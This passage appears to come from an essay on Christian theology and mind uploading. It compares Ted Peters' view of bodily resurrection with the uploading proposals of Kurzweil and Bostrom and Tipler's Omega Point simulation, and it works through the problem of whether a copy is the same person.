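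Olson thinks the comparison with a book creates a different problem. Two copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same book, so if Jane is a pattern, two computers could have her at once. But a pattern cannot change. When someone moves a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern does not become round. Jane does change, for example when she falls asleep. If she is instead one particular *instance* of a pattern, she can change, but it is unclear how she could leave the matter that makes up that instance.

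Uploaders need to say what is supposed to move, though the objection does not make them dualists. They might answer that Jane is a process. Kurzweil compared a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which changes and passes through new water. This answer helps the case for gradual replacement, where the process never stops, much more than the case for scanning, where somebody uses a description to start a similar process elsewhere.

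Victoria Lorrimar, a theologian who has written on uploading and embodied cognition, worries that uploading would change how we think, because our thinking draws on bodily experience. For example, we call a welcome warm because affectionate contact warms us, and we say that prices climb because we have watched water rise in a glass. She concludes that any mind a computer had would not be a human mind, since human minds are embodied in human bodies.

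The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom has a good answer to much of this. He thinks it is a misunderstanding that uploads would have to be disembodied. An upload could have a simulated body with the same sensations as a biological one, enjoy food and drink in virtual reality, and rent a robot body to visit the physical world. If thought needs a body mainly for sensation and action, a sufficiently detailed simulation could supply both. Lorrimar knows this answer, and she grants that uploads would at first understand bodily metaphors from memory, much as people who go deaf late in life keep their speech patterns, but she is less sure how their language would develop afterwards. Still, she does not want theologians simply to protest, because the imperishable body that Paul describes would also be radically different from the present one.

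Bostrom's answer addresses Peters' concern less well. Peters expects God to raise and transform the whole person, whereas a simulated body, however pleasant, would be a substitute made by a technician.

### Would God know an upload?

Suppose an upload is conscious and remembers Jane's life. On Peters' relational view, God's call depends on no human capacity, so it is hard to see why running on silicon would prevent God from relating to the upload. On Murphy's physicalism, ordinary mental faculties explain the capacity for religious experience, so an upload with those faculties could presumably pray.

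It is harder to settle whether God would relate to the upload as *Jane*. If she survives the scan, God's relationship with her presumably stays with her, and the upload is a new person with her memories. If the scan kills her, she depends on God like anyone else who has died. The technicians may have copied everything in her brain, but God's relationship with her was never stored there. God could choose to continue Jane's life in the machine, but her survival would then depend on God's choice, which the technicians could not guarantee.

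Olson asks what would happen if technicians made two uploads of Jane at once. They cannot both be Jane, because they are two people and she is one, and nothing about the machines makes either a better candidate. Peters could say that God knows which of them is Jane, or that neither is. But if God relates to one of them as Jane because it already is Jane, something other than the relationship makes it Jane. If it becomes Jane because God relates to it that way, God could apparently turn a stranger into Jane in the same way.

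Peters could answer that God's relationship with Jane has a history, which includes her body, her family and everything that happened to her, and that a stranger has no part in it. Her embodied life would then be part of what identifies her, as Peters would want. But an upload would remember that life and would exist because of it, so he would still need to explain why the upload has no claim to the same history.

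## Digital immortality and the resurrection of the body

Peters had criticised a computer model of the soul in "Resurrection of the Very Embodied Soul?", published in *Neuroscience and the Person* in 1999, six years before the *Dialog* essay. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists had argued that if no soul can exist without a body, the Christian hope of eternal life contradicts science. According to Counterbalance, Peters answered that neuroscience and Christianity agree on the main point, that human beings are embodied selves.

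### Two pictures of salvation

Christians have two ways of imagining eternal life, and Peters thought that until recently nobody had forced theologians to separate them. In the older view, drawn mainly from ancient Hebrew thought, a person is entirely physical, dies completely, and lives again only because God raises her. In the later view, which owes more to Greek philosophy, a person is a body and a soul, and the soul survives alone until God reunites it with a body. Aquinas held a version of the later view. According to Counterbalance, he believed that Christian doctrine required an immortal soul to which the body would return at the general resurrection.

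Both views end with the resurrection of the body, but a Christian who stops believing in a separable soul can no longer say that a surviving soul connects the person who died with the person who rises. In the Hebrew view, nothing of the person exists between death and resurrection, so something else has to connect the one who died with the one who rises.

### Tipler's resurrection by computer

The American physicist Frank Tipler thought the dead could be resurrected from information. Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, defined a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test. He agreed that personality dies with the brain. But he expected intelligent life to spread until it controlled the whole universe, which would then collapse to a final point, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. Light from everyone who ever lived would converge there, and the minds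 of the far future could use the information it carried to simulate each dead person exactly.

Tipler argued that such a simulation would be alive. If a computer modeled a city down to every atom of every inhabitant, the simulated people could do whatever real people do to check that they exist, such as noticing that they think, and get the same result. Tipler concluded that a perfect simulation and its original are the same thing, because nothing distinguishes them. That conclusion goes too far, because although the inhabitants might be unable to tell the difference, anyone outside the computer could, and two computers running the same model would contain two cities.

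Unlike Kurzweil's scheme, Tipler's does not require scanning people before they die. The resurrected would not have to relive their old lives. The Omega Point could give a woman who died at ninety the memories she had at death and the body she had at twenty, and let her continue her life from there.

Peters rejected this in the 1999 essay. He held that belief in the resurrection does not depend on any natural process that scientists or philosophers could identify. It depends on the resurrection of Jesus, which Christians believe people witnessed, and includes the hope that God will bring about a new creation. Tipler, by contrast, called his theory "pure physics" and accepted that later discoveries might refute it. The theory's first prediction was that the universe must eventually stop expanding and collapse. In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion is speeding up, which makes a collapse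 look unlikely. Peters' hope avoids that danger, but it depends on a historical claim and fails if Jesus did not rise from the dead.

Pannenberg, whom Peters follows on much else, was friendlier to Tipler. In a 1989 reply, Pannenberg wrote that a simulation "seems sufficient to secure identity with the former person," provided that sharing in God's eternity also transforms that person. He objected that Tipler had left out Christ and had said too little about evil. He argued that if the risen Christ already shares God's rule over the universe, life does not have to move into computers to have a future. Pannenberg (1995), in *Breaking a Taboo*, even thought that Tipler should embarrass theologians who had quietly dropped the resurrection, but he added that the Christian hope does not depend on Tipler's account.

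Peters took an idea about time from Pannenberg, who followed the sixth-century philosopher Boethius in his view of eternity. *Time in Eternity* explains that, in this view, all created things are present to God at once but keep their order in time. Eternity in this sense is neither timelessness nor endless time. For example, Jane Smith's childhood is over for her but still present to God. Peters connects the resurrection with God's act of taking time up into eternity, and he says God provides for a person's identity even when her body disintegrates.

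### Uploading and resurrection compared

Peters made his most direct comparison in a Patheos post, *Radical Life Extension?* (2024). The page is dated March 2024, but he probably wrote it by early 2022, because it advertises books due that year. He invites readers to tick one of four boxes: death as the end, radical life extension, cybernetic immortality or resurrection. The table compares the last two with Tipler's proposal.

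| | Uploading (Kurzweil) | Simulation (Tipler) | Resurrection (Peters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Technicians | Intelligent life at the end of the universe | God |
| What bridges death? | A scan or backup | Light carrying information about the dead | God, who preserves the person's identity |
| What kind of body results? | Robotic, virtual or synthetic | Simulated, at any age | Transformed and imperishable |
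| Does the world change? | Not necessarily | The dead wake in a simulated world | God renews the whole cosmos |
| What does the hope rest on? | Technical progress | A theory of cosmology | Easter and God's promise |

Peters' account of the resurrected body relies on 1 Corinthians 15:42–44, where St Paul compares burial to sowing a seed. The body is buried perishable, dishonoured and weak, and is raised imperishable, glorious and powerful. Paul calls the buried body a *soma psychikon*, which Peters translates as an ensouled body, a body with a mind. Peters infers that the soul and the intelligence die along with the flesh. Paul calls the raised body a *soma pneumatikon*, or spiritual body, which Peters says is "still a body, only healed," rather than something ethereal.

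In his closing comments on the Jamie Fowler interview on Patheos, Peters contrasts the resurrected body with "the disembodied cybernetic mind." The contrast is too simple, because Kurzweil and Bostrom imagined bodies for uploaded minds. Even *From San Junipero to Eternity?*, a *Zygon* article hostile to uploading, describes uploads as "otherwise-embodied."

The promise of a healed body raises difficulties too. The *Zygon* article describes its author's brother, Alisdair, who suffered a severe brain injury at the age of eight. He struggled to form new memories and could read only the simplest texts until he died, shortly before his eighteenth birthday. An upload of Alisdair would keep the injury unless somebody repaired it, and that person would have to decide which capacities to restore and what counted as success. The author would rather trust God with those decisions than the designers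 of a virtual world. But some theologians of disability, including Nancy Eiesland, object to a resurrection that erases disability, since a disability can be part of who someone is. Even if God decides, it remains unclear how much Alisdair could change before he became somebody else. Pannenberg admitted in 1995 that Christians have this problem, because they expect the dead to keep their identity and be fully transformed.

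Peters also expects God to transform the world along with the people in it, whereas uploads would go on living in this one. In his 2024 article, he calls the result "an unredeemed immortality." In the Patheos post, he bases the point on Genesis, where God expelled Adam and Eve from Eden to keep them from eating from the tree of life and living forever in their sin. Peters concludes that "death is God's gift." He also quotes the scholar Neela Bhattacharya Saxena, who makes a similar objection from a Buddhist perspective. She thinks cybernetic immortality would only prolong stress and frustrated craving without freeing people from them.

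Saxena's complaint is hard to answer for anyone who expects uploading to bring contentment. Peters' version has two weaknesses. First, an upload could still die, as he recognises when he jokes that it would last as long as somebody paid the electricity bill. Second, Paul writes a few verses later, in 1 Corinthians 15:51, that not everyone will die but everyone will be changed. If God can transform people who are still alive, a very long life would not prevent him from transforming them. Peters' argument works against treating uploading as salvation, but it gives much less reason to refuse extra years.

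Peters ends his comments on the Fowler interview by saying that there is "no consonance" between the two hopes. But both are hopes that the same person will live again in a different body, so believers in either have to explain what makes her the same person.

### Jane and her copy

Suppose technicians scan Jane without harming her, and she goes home to dinner. That evening they start the emulation, which remembers lying down in the scanner and asks why it is not at home. Both sincerely claim to be Jane. But what happens to one does not affect the other. If the technicians switched off the emulation, for example, Jane would not notice. They are therefore two people, and the one who went home has the better claim to be Jane because her body and brain continued without a break.

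Now suppose the scan kills her. The emulation is exactly what it was in the first case. If it was not Jane then, it is hard to see how killing her could make it Jane.

Some defenders of uploading answer that a person is a series of stages, each of which turns into the next, and that the series can branch. Jane and the emulation would then share a past, and neither would be a fake. This view is consistent, but it offers less than most people want from immortality. The biological Jane will still die, and it may be little comfort to her that the emulation will not.

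Resurrection, like uploading, raises the question of whether the result is the same person or a replica. If Jane dies completely and her body decays, God might much later make a woman with Jane's memories and character and a body that cannot perish. God could presumably have made that woman while Jane was still alive, and then everyone would have called her a replica. It is unclear why Jane's death should make any difference. A believer in the surviving soul can reply that the risen woman has Jane's soul, but Peters cannot, because he says that death is total.

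Paul's comparison of resurrection to a seed's growth explains how a body could change greatly and remain the same body, but not how a person could return after ceasing to exist. A seed "looks dead," as Peters puts it, but a living plant grows out of it without interruption. If the seed had rotted away and God had put a flower in its place, we would call it a new flower.

Peters' answer is that God preserves Jane's identity. This could mean that God remembers everything about her and makes her again from memory, but that would amount to restoring her from a backup, though one kept more reliably. Pannenberg (1997) comes close to this view in *Modern Cosmology*. He says that resurrection needs no material continuity, since our bodies exchange their matter throughout life anyway, and that identity lies in a "programme" contained in the soul, an idea he credits to Aquinas. Kurzweil started from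 the same fact about the body and reached nearly the same conclusion. If the programme is enough, an upload that runs it has as good a claim to be Jane as the resurrected woman does. In his 2005 guide, Peters set a stricter condition for physicalists, that some physical identity must carry over, but it is unclear what could meet that condition once the body is gone.

Pannenberg's view of eternity suggests a better answer. If every moment of Jane's life is present to God, then God has the life itself and not just a record of it, and in the resurrection he transforms that life instead of building a second one from a description. No technician could do this, because a scan describes only Jane's brain on one afternoon. But the philosopher John Hick, whom Tipler quotes, objected that an eternity containing only the lives we have already lived would be little good to someone whose life was stunted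 and joyless. Peters expects healing, so something new must happen to Jane, and he needs a reason to count the new part as a continuation of *her* life.

Peters has therefore moved the problem more than he has solved it. If God preserves Jane's identity, then the risen woman will be Jane, but this doesn't explain what makes her Jane. In the abstract of the 2005 essay, Peters calls the soul's relation to God decisive for resurrection. This means that Jane depends on God, but Peters doesn't explain there how she comes back. Adding that God would never make two Janes doesn't help, because a single replica is still a replica. A believer may be content with this, since people often rely on a promise without knowing how the other party will keep it. But a believer who uses the copy problem against uploading can't ignore it when discussing resurrection.

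### Could Christians welcome an upload?

Calvin Mercer, a professor of religion at East Carolina University, answered Peters in *Dialog* ten years after the journal published Peters' essay. In *Bodies and Persons*, Mercer (2015) treated Peters' criticism of radical transhumanism as a useful caution but wanted theologians to be more open. He agreed that Christians hope for a bodily resurrection, but pointed out that an uploaded intelligence could have a virtual or robotic body. He asked why God's promise should not apply to it if it were also a person.

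Mercer developed the idea in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings* (2020). He takes as his precedent Paul's quarrel with Christians who wanted Gentile converts to be circumcised. Paul insisted that nobody had to alter their body to be right with God, and the church accepted a new category of believer. Mercer also borrows the theologian Philip Hefner's description of humans as "created co-creators" to argue that God could create an upload through the work of engineers. He admits that Gentiles were unquestionably human and that uploads are a much harder case. He leaves open whether uploads would have free will or be fallen.

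This is a good reply to anyone who thinks God could have nothing to do with an upload, but it does not show that Jane can survive by becoming one. *Bodies and Persons* is about whether God's promise could extend to a new kind of person. Peters could accept that it could and still deny that Jane has escaped death, because on this account making an upload is more like having a child than continuing to live.

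Cryonics, the practice of preserving legally dead people until doctors can treat whatever killed them, would avoid most of this difficulty. A revived patient would have her original brain, so she would have a much stronger claim than an emulation to be the person who died. In *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics*, Mercer uses cryonics as a thought experiment to test whether Christian theology can cope with such technologies.

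In his dissertation, *The Desire to Upload*, Seth Villegas concludes that Christian theologians and transhumanists disagree mainly about supernaturalism, or how much God intervenes in history and directs what people do. He therefore thinks transhumanists can find common ground with Christian naturalists. He also separates three things that people call digital immortality. In the weak form, a chatbot gives programmed responses. In the mimetic form, a machine holds a perfect but unchanging copy of someone. In the strong form, which is the only one that could compete with resurrection, the digital person is fully conscious and continues to change.

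Christians and transhumanists disagree about what kind of unending life is worth having, as well as about who could provide it. Villegas is right about how each side expects the dead to live again, since Peters' hope requires God to do what nature cannot. But Pannenberg welcomed Tipler's proposal for a resurrection with nothing supernatural in it, and still objected to what it left out about Christ and evil. Saxena's complaint would also stand even if everyone agreed about miracles.

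In his 2024 article, Peters prefers "Transhumanist Christianity" to "Christian Transhumanism" because the noun matters more and he wants Christianity to set the aims. Christians could then examine transhumanist proposals and choose among them, provided they thank God for human creativity, treat technology only as a means, and remain realistic about sin while relying on God's grace for salvation. Peters also largely endorses the moderate transhumanism of the philosopher Benedikt Göcke, who would let people enhance their abilities as long as they remain free moral agents, but would not replace humanity with a posthuman species.

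These terms allow much medicine and enhancement but exclude uploading as a route to salvation, and Göcke's limit would exclude a plan to turn everyone into software. They do not obviously rule out emulating a brain for research, and they do not address what Christians would owe the emulation if it became conscious and asked to join a church. Mercer is more helpful on this question, citing Pope Francis, who said in 2014 that he would baptise Martians if they asked.
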